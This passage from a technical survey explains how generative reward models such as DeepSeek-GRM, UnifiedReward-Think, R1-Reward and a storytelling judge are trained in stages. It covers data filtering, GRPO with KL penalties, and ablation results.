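Whether to train on the small or the large set first depends on what is scarce. Suppose a company has 4 million pairs with doubtful labels and can afford only 350,000 clean ones. If it trains on the clean pairs first, later training on the noisy pairs may overwrite what the model learned. Since clean labels are scarce here, it makes sense to save them for last, when they can correct earlier mistakes.

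Now suppose the company can buy reliable labels for any pair but doesn't know which of its 4 million pairs are worth labeling. If it trains a model on a small set first, it can use the model's errors or uncertainty to choose which other pairs to label. A model trained only at the end would come too late to help with that choice.

A small set may also have to come first because the rest of the training data depends on it. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) set out to make GRAM's successor explain its verdicts, but few preference datasets include explanations. The team therefore used about 40,500 examples with written reasons to train a separate explanation model, which gives reasons for a given label. This model wrote reasons for a million labeled pairs, and the team trained the first version of the reward model on them. In each of three further rounds, the reward model labeled 500,000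 new pairs and the explanation model explained the labels.

Training on a large noisy set first also requires that the model can learn something useful from that set. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve Skywork's reward model over the seed model, although that experiment had no final stage on clean data to correct for them. Cohere relabeled its noisy pairs, and 01.AI tested its public datasets before using them, so neither trained on raw public labels.

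A direct test would train one model on the noisy pairs and then the clean ones, another in the reverse order, and a third on the shuffled mixture. All three would need the same soft labels and learning-rate schedule. Otherwise, the clean pairs might appear to work better at the end only because the learning rate was lower there. The shuffled run should have a version that gives clean pairs extra weight, since Cohere's small second-stage batches also weight them more heavily.

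A company could also combine the two approaches by training a reward model on cheap pairs, using it to choose which pairs people should label, and then training it further on those labels. The first stage would then give the model general competence and reveal where it is weak. Cohere and 01.AI chose their clean pairs by label quality or the size of the preference, and neither describes using the first-stage model's errors to decide what people should label next.

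## DeepSeek-GRM: filtered fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning held close to a reference

Cohere could not use the usual KL penalty on its scalar reward model. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied one to DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University. They fine-tuned a language model on filtered assessments as a cold start, then trained it using GRPO with the penalty. As is standard, the cold-start model provided both the starting weights for GRPO and the frozen reference for the penalty.

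### Principles, critique, scores

DeepSeek-GRM takes a prompt and one or more answers. It writes principles, which are criteria suited to that prompt, then critiques each answer, and finally scores each one, normally from 1 to 10.

In one example, a user asks for an exam review in behavioral neuroscience with plenty of analogies. The model gives 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage, and 20% each to clarity and engagement. It scores the two answers 8 and 9, which matches the label. A scalar model that the team trained for comparison scored the other answer higher.

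The idea of writing principles came from a small experiment on the hard chat questions in RewardBench. Gemma-2-27B, an open language model from Google, picked the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. With principles from GPT-4o that had already led to a correct verdict, it reached 68.0%. The 68.0% figure probably overstates the benefit, because the team used the test labels to choose which principles to keep, and principles chosen that way can contain hints about the right answer.

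### The cold start: rejective fine-tuning

DeepSeek-V2.5, a language model with 236 billion parameters, wrote the assessments for the cold start. It judged each prompt three times, and the team applied two filters:

- They discarded every assessment with a wrong verdict.
- They discarded the whole prompt if all three verdicts were right, because it was too easy.

Liu and colleagues call this rejective fine-tuning. A prompt with one or two correct verdicts contributes that many examples, and a prompt with none is left out.

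The hardest prompts would therefore disappear. To keep some of them, the team also sampled assessments with the best answer included in the prompt, and kept those whose verdict matched it. A model given the answer can write a plausible critique without checking anything, and these "hinted" assessments sometimes contained such shortcuts, especially on reasoning problems.

A bad assessment can also pass the filter by luck. A judge that flipped a coin would be right once or twice in three tries on 75% of pairs, and the filter would keep all of those pairs. The filter checks verdicts but not the reasons for them, which is the weakness Lai and colleagues found in reinforcement learning.

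The two stages used these data and settings:

| | Cold start | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.07 million general instructions and 186,000 filtered assessments | 237,000 examples |
| Updates | 900 | 900 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Time on 128 A100 GPUs | 19.2 hours | 15.6 hours |

Only 15% of the cold-start data trained the model to judge answers. The rest was ordinary instruction data, which the model needed because it started from a version of Gemma-2-27B that had not been instruction-tuned.

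Both stages used preference labels from the same collections, some internal to DeepSeek and some public, including UltraFeedback and Skywork's 80,000 pairs. For the second stage, the team also removed prompts that a smaller model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, judged correctly in all three attempts. In both stages, the team used a model other than the cold-start model to identify prompts that were too easy, so this is not active selection based on the trained model's own errors.

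### The second stage: a reward for the verdict

During reinforcement learning, the model writes four assessments of each prompt. A program reads the scores and applies this rule:

+1 if the labeled best answer scores higher than every other answer

+1 if there is only one answer and its score equals its label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect)

−1 otherwise

Scores of 8 and 9 in the neuroscience example earn +1 because the label favors the second answer. Scores of 9 and 9 earn −1, which pushes the model to separate close answers. Scores of 2 and 9 also earn +1, so the rule doesn't teach the model how large a gap should be.

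The reward rule also doesn't evaluate the principles or the critique. An assessment without readable scores presumably gets −1, but one that omits the principles still gets the full reward if the model guesses correctly. Only the KL penalty discourages the model from omitting the principles.

### The KL penalty and its optimum

For a single prompt, let *π*(*y*) be the probability that the model in training writes output *y*, and *π*₀(*y*) the probability that the frozen reference writes it. Let *r*(*y*) be the reward and *β* the penalty's coefficient. Training tries to maximize

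Σ *π*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *π*(*y*) ln[*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)]

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible model in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term *λ*(Σ *π*(*y*) − 1) and sets the derivative with respect to each *π*(*y*) to zero:

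*r*(*y*) − *β*(ln[*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)] + 1) + *λ* = 0

Solving for ln *π*(*y*) gives

ln *π*(*y*) = ln *π*₀(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/*β* + constant

The constant is the same for every output. Taking exponentials and dividing by the total gives the optimum:

*π*\*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of *π*₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this optimum is unique and notes that the same form is called the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

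Suppose the reference reaches the correct verdict with probability 0.6, and a correct verdict earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. With a coefficient of 1, the correct verdict has a weight of 0.6 × e, or 1.63, and the wrong one has a weight of 0.4. The optimal probability of a correct verdict is 1.63/2.03, or 0.80.

With a coefficient of 3, the same calculation gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.68, only slightly above the reference model's. With a coefficient of 0.1, the correct verdict's weight grows by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and its probability is 0.99997.

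### What a small coefficient still protects

At small coefficients, the penalty hardly restrains changes that the reward favors. Raising the share of correct verdicts from 60% to 100%, with nothing else changed, adds ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, to the KL divergence. At a coefficient of 0.08, that increases the penalty by only 0.04, while the average reward rises by 0.4.

The same coefficient preserves behavior that doesn't affect the reward. If two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the optimal model as in the reference. Suppose three-quarters of the reference's correct assessments compare the answers point by point and the rest give a verdict without doing so. The optimal model's correct assessments will have the same three-to-one split at any coefficient above zero.

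The KL penalty is also large when the model loses a firm habit. If the reference writes principles 99% of the time and the trained model drifts to 50%, the KL divergence rises by about 1.6. At a coefficient of 0.08, that adds a penalty of 0.13, three times the penalty for making every verdict correct, and the drift earns no reward to offset it. A coefficient too small to keep verdicts from changing can therefore still preserve a format.

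The penalty for moving away from the reference also preserves bad habits from the cold start, such as shallow critiques, and may preserve a lack of variety. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, when the penalty is weak and correct outputs earn equal rewards, the optimal policy itself tends to concentrate on a few outputs.

The reference also limits which outputs the model can learn to produce through reinforcement learning. The formula multiplies the reference's probability for each output, so an output with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however large its reward. A cold start can give careful critiques a high enough starting probability for reinforcement learning to increase it.

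### How GRPO changes the scale

These coefficients don't carry over directly to GRPO, because it standardizes each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, explains that standard GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than in the reward. Standardizing therefore rescales the reward but not the penalty.

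If three of four assessments are right, each correct one gets a standardized reward of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. These values would be the same if the original reward were 1 for a correct assessment and 0 for a wrong one, so DeepSeek's choice of −1 instead of 0 makes no difference here.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in large groups, standardizing the rewards works like multiplying the penalty coefficient by their standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a 60% chance of success, the standard deviation is 0.49, so a coefficient of 1 acts like 0.49. As the model gets more verdicts right, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty becomes even weaker.

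Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives a formula for following this process round by round. Each round finds the optimum using the standard deviation from the round before. Applied to the example above, it gives these probabilities of a correct verdict:

| Coefficient | Without standardizing | GRPO, first round | GRPO, after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
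| 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 | nearly 1 |
| 0.1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

With standardized rewards, even a coefficient of 1 eventually stops restraining the verdict.

GRPO's penalty also differs slightly from the one in the derivation. It estimates the KL divergence from sampled outputs, and Vojnovic and Yun show that near the end of training, the estimate affects the model as if the divergence were measured in the opposite direction, from the reference to the trained model. The optimal probabilities are then no longer exactly exponential in the reward, although outputs with equal rewards still have the same relative probabilities as in the reference model.

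For a question with one right and one wrong answer, their formulas give the right answer a probability of at least 1 − *β* in groups of two, and at least 1/(1 + *β*²) in very large groups. These minimums hold however rarely the reference gives the right answer, as long as it sometimes does. At DeepSeek-GRM's coefficient of 0.08, they are 0.92 and 0.994. The minimum for its groups of four presumably falls between these.

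### Why the penalty matters in a short run

All these formulas describe where training would end with unlimited time and a model flexible enough to treat every prompt separately. Real runs usually stop much earlier. Mroueh used GRPO with a coefficient of 0.1 to train a half-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems. Its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5% after one pass over the data, while the optimum for a problem the reference solves 21% of the time is close to 100%. Part of the shortfall came from problems the reference never solved, on which the model made little progress, as the theory predicts.

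In a run that stops early, the penalty mainly affects the path the model takes during training. With only four assessments per prompt, chance strongly affects each update. If the one correct assessment in a group happens to skip the principles, the update makes skipping them more likely, even though skipping them had nothing to do with the verdict. Such accidents should cancel out over enough prompts, but until then they can move the model far from the reference. The penalty pulls it back, more strongly the further it has moved.

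When all four verdicts agree, the reward gives no signal, and the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that affects the model's outputs. This happens in about two-thirds of groups for a pair that the model judges correctly 90% of the time.

### The coefficients DeepSeek tried

DeepSeek used a format reward to train its reasoning model R1. For DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues dropped that reward and relied on a larger KL coefficient "to ensure the format and avoid severe biases".

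They tried coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and found 0.08 the most stable. When the coefficient was too small, the model tended to collapse on a few parts of the benchmarks, such as the chat questions in RewardBench and the harmlessness questions in RMB, and became biased towards others.

A likely explanation for this difference is that the prompts share one set of weights, so updates that help with mathematics can damage judgments about chat. A stronger penalty discourages such side effects. The formula for the optimum can't explain the difference, because at either 0.01 or 0.08 the optimal model would nearly always give the correct verdict on every training prompt.

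The team doesn't give scores for each coefficient, so the size of the collapse is unknown. The best value was also the largest one tried, so 0.2 might have been better still. And the team evidently noticed the collapse on the same benchmarks it used for the final results, so the choice of coefficient may be partly tuned to them.

The learning rate was less than a tenth of the cold start's, which also limited how far the model could move in 900 updates. The team does not describe resetting the reference, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaced its own with the latest policy because training could last thousands of steps.

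Even at 0.08, the gains from reinforcement learning were uneven. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 79.2% to 83.8%, but accuracy on chat fell from 94.7% to 94.1%. The model's assessments grew longest on the reasoning questions and hardly changed in length on chat, so it may have learned to use more computation where that helped.

### Which stage contributes more

The team trained versions of the model without the filtered assessments, without reinforcement learning, and without either. All four versions below kept the general instruction data.

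| Training | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81.5 | 61.8 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 84.0 | 63.2 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Filtered assessments only | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| Both | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

Neither stage clearly contributes more. The filtered assessments add 2.7 points on their own and reinforcement learning adds 2.6, a difference too small to interpret without repeated runs. Liu and colleagues emphasize online training because reinforcement learning helped so much without the cold start, but the same table is equally good evidence for the cold start.

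The gains from the two stages also overlap. If they were independent, using both stages would add 5.3 points, but it adds only 3.8. After either stage, adding the other improves the score by just 1.1 or 1.2 points. Both stages reward correct verdicts on similar data, so it makes sense that the model learns some of the same things from each.

The version with reinforcement learning only had already been trained on general instructions, so it did not truly test skipping the first stage. The general instruction data mattered more than either judging stage. Removing it lowered the cold-start model's average from 68.8 to 63.3. This supports the earlier suggestion that ordinary post-training can provide much of the benefit of a cold start.

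The ablation also doesn't show that two stages are better than one longer stage. The full model trained for about 35 hours, while the version without reinforcement learning stopped after the cold start. The team didn't extend either stage alone to match the full model's training time, or mix the two kinds of training in a single run.

Within the cold start, the ordinary assessments helped more than the hinted ones. Removing the ordinary ones lowered the average by 1.4 points, while removing the hinted ones lowered it by 0.8, which fits the team's concern about shortcuts.

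Other choices affected scores at least as much as a whole training stage did. When the full model didn't write principles, its average fell by 2.4 points. Removing the mathematics data lowered its RewardBench score by 3.0 points, compared with 1.5 for skipping reinforcement learning and 2.0 for skipping the filtered assessments. The largest loss was on hard chat questions, where accuracy fell from 78.3% to 70.4%.

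The team also used both stages to train a more conventional judge, which names a winner instead of scoring each answer. It averaged 67.8, a point lower than DeepSeek-GRM did after the cold start alone. The judge had somewhat less data for reinforcement learning because it could use only pairs, but training in two stages evidently didn't guarantee a better reward model.

### Where reinforcement learning helped most

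Reinforcement learning made a larger difference when the model judged each prompt several times, with some randomness, and a program added up each answer's scores. Different assessments may start from different principles, so the total can reflect more considerations than any one assessment.

| | One random assessment | Eight assessments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 67.8 | 69.3 |
| Cold start and reinforcement learning | 67.9 | 70.6 |

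Reinforcement learning added only 0.1 points with a single random assessment, but 1.3 points with eight combined. Combining assessments corrected more errors after this training, perhaps because the individual assessments had fewer mistakes in common. An ablation that tested only single random assessments would have missed nearly all of the second stage's benefit.

Combining 32 assessments raised the average to 71.0. The team then trained a scalar model to predict which assessments were correct and counted only the half it rated highest, which raised the average to 72.8, above GPT-4o's 71.3.

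DeepSeek-GRM's advantage over scalar models depended on the task. A scalar model trained from the same base model on the second stage's preference data averaged 68.6. It scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM on questions with checkable answers (66.7 compared with 59.8) but lower on RMB (57.9 compared with 69.0).

Liu and colleagues also compare repeated judging with using a larger model. With 32 assessments, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 on RewardBench, while a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4. But the larger version had trained on only 50,000 filtered assessments and had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of the second stage.

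Repeated judging also takes a lot of compute during policy training, when a reward model must score a very large number of answers. The team says low efficiency is an obstacle to using DeepSeek-GRM this way and leaves such training for future work, so it has not tested whether the model's benchmark gains lead to a better policy.

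## UnifiedReward-Think and R1-Reward: a second stage on hard comparisons

DeepSeek removed the easiest prompts from DeepSeek-GRM's second stage. Two other generative reward models from 2025, UnifiedReward-Think and R1-Reward, have a stricter filter and use reinforcement learning only on comparisons that a model got wrong at least once. Both judge material that includes images or video as well as text. UnifiedReward-Think uses comparisons that the model being trained got wrong, while R1-Reward uses those missed by GPT-4o, the teacher that wrote its cold-start data.

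### UnifiedReward-Think: training on its own errors

In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) started from UnifiedReward, a reward model for images and video that judges with little or no reasoning. They wanted it to score each candidate on several qualities, add up the scores and name a winner. In one example, the model compares two generated pictures of a boy eating ramen. It gives the first 9 for matching the caption, 8 for aesthetics and 9 for realism, a total of 26. The second totals 22, so the model picks the first.

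The team collected about 105,000 comparisons. Some 43,000 were between generated images and 16,000 between generated videos. Another 30,000 compared answers to questions about images, and 17,000 did the same for videos. Training had three steps:

1. For the cold start, GPT-4o wrote assessments of randomly chosen image pairs. The team kept only those with the right verdict and fine-tuned the model on 5,000 of them.
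2. The model then judged the remaining 100,000 or so comparisons. The team fine-tuned it on its own correct assessments, a step known as rejection sampling.
3. The comparisons it had judged wrongly became the data for GRPO.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many comparisons the model got right or wrong. After the cold start, it scored between 67% and 77% on the main benchmarks. If it was about as accurate on the training pool, roughly 23,000 to 33,000 comparisons would have been left for GRPO, though the true number may be lower because UnifiedReward had probably seen some of this data before.

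During GRPO, the model wrote eight assessments of each comparison. Each assessment earned 1 point for marking off its reasoning and answer in the required format and 1 point for the right verdict. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.04, half that of DeepSeek-GRM, which had no separate format reward.

The reward doesn't check the reasoning. The team argues that a correct verdict implies sound reasoning because the model has to derive the verdict from its scores. But a model could pick a winner first and then assign scores to match, and when Lai and colleagues checked the reasons behind correct verdicts directly, they found many that were unsound.

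The selection is also slightly out of date when GRPO begins, because the model made those errors before rejection sampling, which may have corrected some of them.

### What each step added

The table shows accuracy after each step. VLRewardBench tests judgments of answers about images, and its 1,250 questions cover general queries, hallucination and reasoning. The other columns give accuracy in judging generated images and videos, excluding ties.

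| Training | VLRewardBench | GenAI-Bench, images | GenAI-Bench, videos | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| After the cold start | 66.9 | 68.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| After rejection sampling | 72.1 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| After GRPO | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 |

The cold start taught the model a format but lowered its accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell about as much on image generation, the only task the cold start covered, as on video generation, so the drop doesn't seem to come from leaving the other tasks out.

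Rejection sampling added more than GRPO in all four columns, although Wang and colleagues say that GRPO brought the largest gains. On VLRewardBench, rejection sampling added 5.2 points and GRPO added 1.7, a gain that chance could explain on a test of 1,250 questions. But part of the gain from rejection sampling only recovered points lost in the cold start. On both video tests, GRPO added more than the cold start and rejection sampling together added to the original UnifiedReward's score.

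Most of the improvement on VLRewardBench came from questions about hallucination, where accuracy rose from 58.1% to 72.7%. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose by less than one percentage point.

The finished model also did well when it gave verdicts without writing any reasoning, scoring 73.1 on VLRewardBench. This is useful because writing assessments slows a generative reward model down. UnifiedReward scored only 69.0 after GRPO training to give verdicts without reasoning, but it skipped the cold start and rejection sampling, so the difference can't be credited to reasoning alone. On the generation benchmarks with ties counted, the finished model was less accurate than UnifiedReward when it gave only verdicts, probably because its new training data contained no ties.

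None of these runs tests the selection rule, because the team did not also run GRPO on the whole pool or on a random sample of it. The team says it used the rule for efficiency, since GRPO takes a lot of compute and teaches the model little on comparisons it already gets right.

### R1-Reward: training on the teacher's errors

*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) needed a much larger cold start. The team began with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a general model for text and images with no special training as a judge. They gathered just over 200,000 comparisons, about half from MM-RLHF, a human-labeled collection. GPT-4o had up to three attempts to write an assessment whose verdict matched the label, and the team recorded how many attempts it needed.

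Zhang and colleagues trained the model with one pass over these assessments. For reinforcement learning, they kept the comparisons that GPT-4o got right only on the second or third attempt, or failed all three times, and made five passes over them. They say the two answers in these pairs differ less, but don't say how many pairs there were. Pairs that GPT-4o got right on a later attempt appear in both stages, while those it failed apparently appear only in the second.

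The number of attempts is a crude measure of difficulty. The team ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, so a second attempt usually repeats the first. So most of the selected comparisons are probably ones where GPT-4o simply disagreed with the label. More randomness in the attempts would have let lucky guesses affect the count, as they do in DeepSeek-GRM's filter.

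### Keeping the training stable

Zhang and colleagues first tried Reinforce++, a relative of GRPO that standardizes rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group. Training collapsed after about 150 steps, and the model wrote garbled text until it reached the length limit. Their version, StableReinforce, makes three changes.

One change in StableReinforce limits the effect of extreme shifts in probability by capping a ratio at 1,000 before calculating the loss. The ratio is a word's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the assessment, and the algorithm multiplies it by a measure of how good the assessment was. If a word's probability has risen from e^(−10) to e^(−0.1), the ratio is nearly 20,000. The usual clipping doesn't limit the loss when the assessment was worse than average, so without the cap a single word can dominate an update.

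StableReinforce also sets any standardized reward above 3 or below −3 to zero. For example, in a batch with 255 correct verdicts and one wrong one, standardizing gives each correct verdict a reward of 0.06 and the wrong one a reward of about −16, which is then set to zero.

This filter can remove the very errors that the second stage is meant to correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong verdict's standardized advantage falls below −3 whenever more than 90% of the batch is correct, so the filter drops every wrong verdict. The full reward has more parts, which would change the exact threshold. Hard comparisons may help by keeping the batch's accuracy below that threshold. GRPO with groups of eight doesn't have this problem, because one wrong verdict among eight gets an advantage of only −2.65.

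The last change concerns the reasoning. The model sometimes argued that one answer was better and then chose the other, and still earned the full reward if the choice matched the label. The team had Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct check whether the reasoning supported the verdict and used this reward:

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term on the right is 1 or 0. A correct, well-formatted verdict earns 2 if the reasoning supports it and 1.5 if it doesn't. A wrong verdict earns at most 0.5, even if the reasoning supports it. The consistency check catches reasoning that contradicts the verdict, but false reasoning that supports a correct verdict can still earn the full reward.

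Zhang and colleagues set the initial KL coefficient to 0, so unlike UnifiedReward-Think, R1-Reward had no penalty for moving away from a frozen reference.

### R1-Reward's results

The next table compares R1-Reward with the best other model in the paper on each of three benchmarks. The last column shows R1-Reward's results when it judges each comparison 15 times and the majority decides.

| Benchmark | Best other model | R1-Reward | R1-Reward, majority of 15 |
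|---|---|---|---|
| VLRewardBench | 67.2 | 71.9 | 76.5 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 71.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward Bench | 82.4 | 80.6 | 86.5 |

R1-Reward's result on Multimodal RewardBench is the most impressive because, according to the team, that benchmark overlaps little with the training data. On MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, R1-Reward ranked first only when it used voting, even though it had trained on the human-labeled data that the benchmark resembles.

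The team also found that at least one of the 15 verdicts was right on nearly every question, and took this as a sign of untapped potential. But each question has only two options, so 15 random guesses would also almost always include a right one.

To test the parts of the method, the team trained several versions on the same comparisons and measured their accuracy on VLRewardBench:

| Version | Accuracy |
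|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 56.4 |
| Cold start only | 64.8 |
| Both stages, without the cap on ratios | 67.4 |
| Both stages, without the filter on rewards | 69.0 |
| Both stages | 71.9 |

Reinforcement learning added 7.1 points to the cold start's score. As with UnifiedReward-Think, the largest gain was on hallucination, from 72.3% to 85.7%. The scalar model did much worse than the cold start alone, but it was trained only on the labels, without GPT-4o's reasoning.

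Zhang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning without the cold start gave poor and unstable results, but they report no score for it. They also don't compare training on the hard comparisons with training on a random sample or the full set, so the 7.1 points measure the value of the second stage as a whole.

*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) later achieved a gain of similar size without additional preference labels for images or video. It used several stages of reinforcement learning to raise accuracy on VLRewardBench from 68.5% to 74.8%.

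### When the teacher and the student disagree

A comparison that is hard for GPT-4o isn't necessarily hard for the model it teaches. Suppose the task is to read a value from a chart with small print, and the two answers are 40 and 46. The correct value is 46. GPT-4o misreads the print and chooses 40 on all three attempts, while the student reads it correctly 95% of the time.

R1-Reward's rule would select this comparison. If the student wrote eight assessments, there is about a two-thirds chance that all eight would be right, in which case their verdicts would give GRPO no training signal. UnifiedReward-Think's rule would probably put the comparison in the rejection-sampling set, because the student would most likely get it right.

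The table adds two more invented comparisons. In the six-fingered hand comparison, one picture has an obvious flaw that the student often misses. In the mislabeled photo comparison, someone marked the worse answer as better. The fourth column gives the chance that the student gets a comparison wrong on a single attempt, in which case UnifiedReward-Think's rule sends it to GRPO. The last column gives the chance that eight assessments include both right and wrong verdicts, as GRPO requires.

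| Comparison | GPT-4o matches the label | Student matches the label | Selected by the student's error | Selected by R1-Reward | Mixed verdicts in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small print | Never | 95% | 5% | Yes | 34% |
| Six-fingered hand | First attempt | 30% | 70% | No | 94% |
| Mislabeled photo | Never | 10% | 90% | Yes | 57% |

The student has the most to learn from the six-fingered hand example, but R1-Reward's rule would leave it out of reinforcement learning. The student would still see GPT-4o's assessment of it during the cold start, but might not learn to spot the flaw from that one example.

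Getting difficulty ratings from a teacher takes almost no extra work, because GPT-4o already has to judge every comparison to write the cold-start data. UnifiedReward-Think's rule, by contrast, requires another pass over the pool with the student. That student must already judge reasonably well, or much of the selection will be due to chance.

The mislabeled photo would probably pass both rules, because neither GPT-4o nor the student agrees with the label and neither rule checks whether the label is right.

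### A storytelling judge trained on its leftovers

A reward model for fiction relies even more on the teacher's failures. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters choose the better story in over 4,000 pairs. The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged each pair in both orders. The team kept a pair for the cold start only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice, which left about 1,400 pairs.

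The second stage used the other 2,600 or more pairs, on which Gemini had either disagreed with the screenwriter or changed its verdict when the order of the stories was reversed. GRPO needs only the label, so the team could use these pairs without a good written assessment. Writing-Zero applied a similar filter to its cold-start data, but here the rejected pairs were also used for training.

The filter may reflect Gemini's inconsistency as much as the stories themselves. On a separate test, Gemini agreed with screenwriters 60% of the time. If its verdicts in the two orders were independent, both would be right on 36% of pairs, which is close to the share it passed here. The match could be a coincidence, because position bias lowers the share it gets right in both orders and real differences in difficulty raise it. But many of the leftover pairs may be ordinary ones that Gemini misjudged by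 chance.

Li and colleagues also added story pairs without human labels, on which several models, including Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed regardless of which story came first. Selecting for agreement makes these pairs easy for strong models, so the second stage mixes easy comparisons with ones the teacher failed on. A KL penalty kept the model close to the cold-start version.

During GRPO, the team adjusted the rewards by how confident the model had been. Confident errors and uncertain correct verdicts counted 1.5 times as much as usual, while confident correct verdicts counted half as much. The teacher had selected the human-labeled data, but this weighting brings the student's own errors back into the design.

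The weighting also affects training when every verdict in a group is correct. Suppose four are uncertain and receive a reward of 1.5 each, and four are confident and receive 0.5. The average is 1, so training makes the uncertain assessments more likely and the confident ones less likely. This could keep the model exploring, but could also make it needlessly unsure of easy cases.

The team tested each stage on 500 pairs labeled by professional screenwriters:

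| Model size | Scalar reward model | Cold start only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 32 billion | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

The second stage added 4.9 to 6.3 points at every size. All three models beat Gemini's 60.0%, even though Gemini had written the reasoning for their cold start. A likely reason is that the second stage continued to use human labels.

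The team also trained a story-writing policy against the reward model. In 62.7% of comparisons, people preferred its stories to those of a policy trained the same way against the scalar reward model. But the team doesn't report training a policy against the cold-start version or running the second stage without the leftover pairs, so the gain could have come from the human-labeled failures, the pairs the models agreed on, or just more training.

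### More signal and more wrong labels

GRPO learns more from moderately hard comparisons because more of its groups contain both right and wrong verdicts. At 99% accuracy, only 8% of groups of eight contain both, compared with nearly all of them at 50%. The share falls again when the model is almost always wrong. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning problems, where the training signal fades and becomes vulnerable to noise if the problems are too trivial or too complex.

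Selecting the comparisons where a model disagrees with the label removes many that are too easy, but keeps those that are too hard. It also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose a pool has 100,000 comparisons and 10% of the labels are wrong. A model that identifies the better answer 80% of the time will disagree with the label on 18,000 correctly labeled comparisons and 8,000 mislabeled ones. Of these 26,000 comparisons, 31% have a wrong label, about three times the rate in the pool.

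The problem gets worse as the selector improves. At 90% accuracy, the model disagrees with 9,000 correct labels and 9,000 wrong ones, so half of the selected data would have wrong labels. R1-Reward has the same problem with GPT-4o as the selector. These figures assume label errors are unrelated to difficulty, but annotators probably make more mistakes on close comparisons, which would raise the share of wrong labels.

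GRPO can then reinforce those errors strongly. If one assessment in eight matches the label, it gets a standardized reward of 2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. This large reward helps the model learn from a rare correct assessment, but if the label is wrong, it reinforces a mistaken one just as strongly.

Rejection sampling does the opposite. In the example with 80% accuracy, the model's judgments match 72,000 correct labels and 2,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 3% of the comparisons kept are mislabeled. This may partly explain why UnifiedReward-Think gained so much from that step, though Wang and colleagues don't measure how many labels were wrong in either set.

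Checking the labels of the selected comparisons would address the problem directly. Skywork measures its model's errors on human-checked pairs, and RLTHF sends suspicious labels to people. UnifiedReward-Think and R1-Reward use the labels unchecked. The storytelling team had labels from professionals, though professionals also differ in their taste in fiction.

### Hard data against random data

None of the three designs compares hard second-stage data with a random set of equal size. The closest test on reward models is ActPRM, where training on selected solutions worked better than training on an equal number of random ones. But ActPRM selected solutions by the model's uncertainty rather than its errors, and both sets got new labels. A rule that selects examples where the model disagrees with existing labels, without relabeling them, is more exposed to wrong labels.

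Research on training language models to reason also provides some evidence. According to a summary on the website OpenTrain, the DeReason method divides problems by difficulty between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and this worked better on science and mathematics benchmarks than dividing the same data at random. However, mathematics problems usually have answers that can be checked, so wrong labels should be less of a danger there than in judgments about pictures or stories.

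Other researchers working on reasoning have questioned whether hard examples should be selected only once. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented* (2025) describes filters that keep adjusting the data to the model's current ability, so a problem can drop out once the model has learned it. R1-Reward instead made five passes over a set chosen before its reinforcement learning began.

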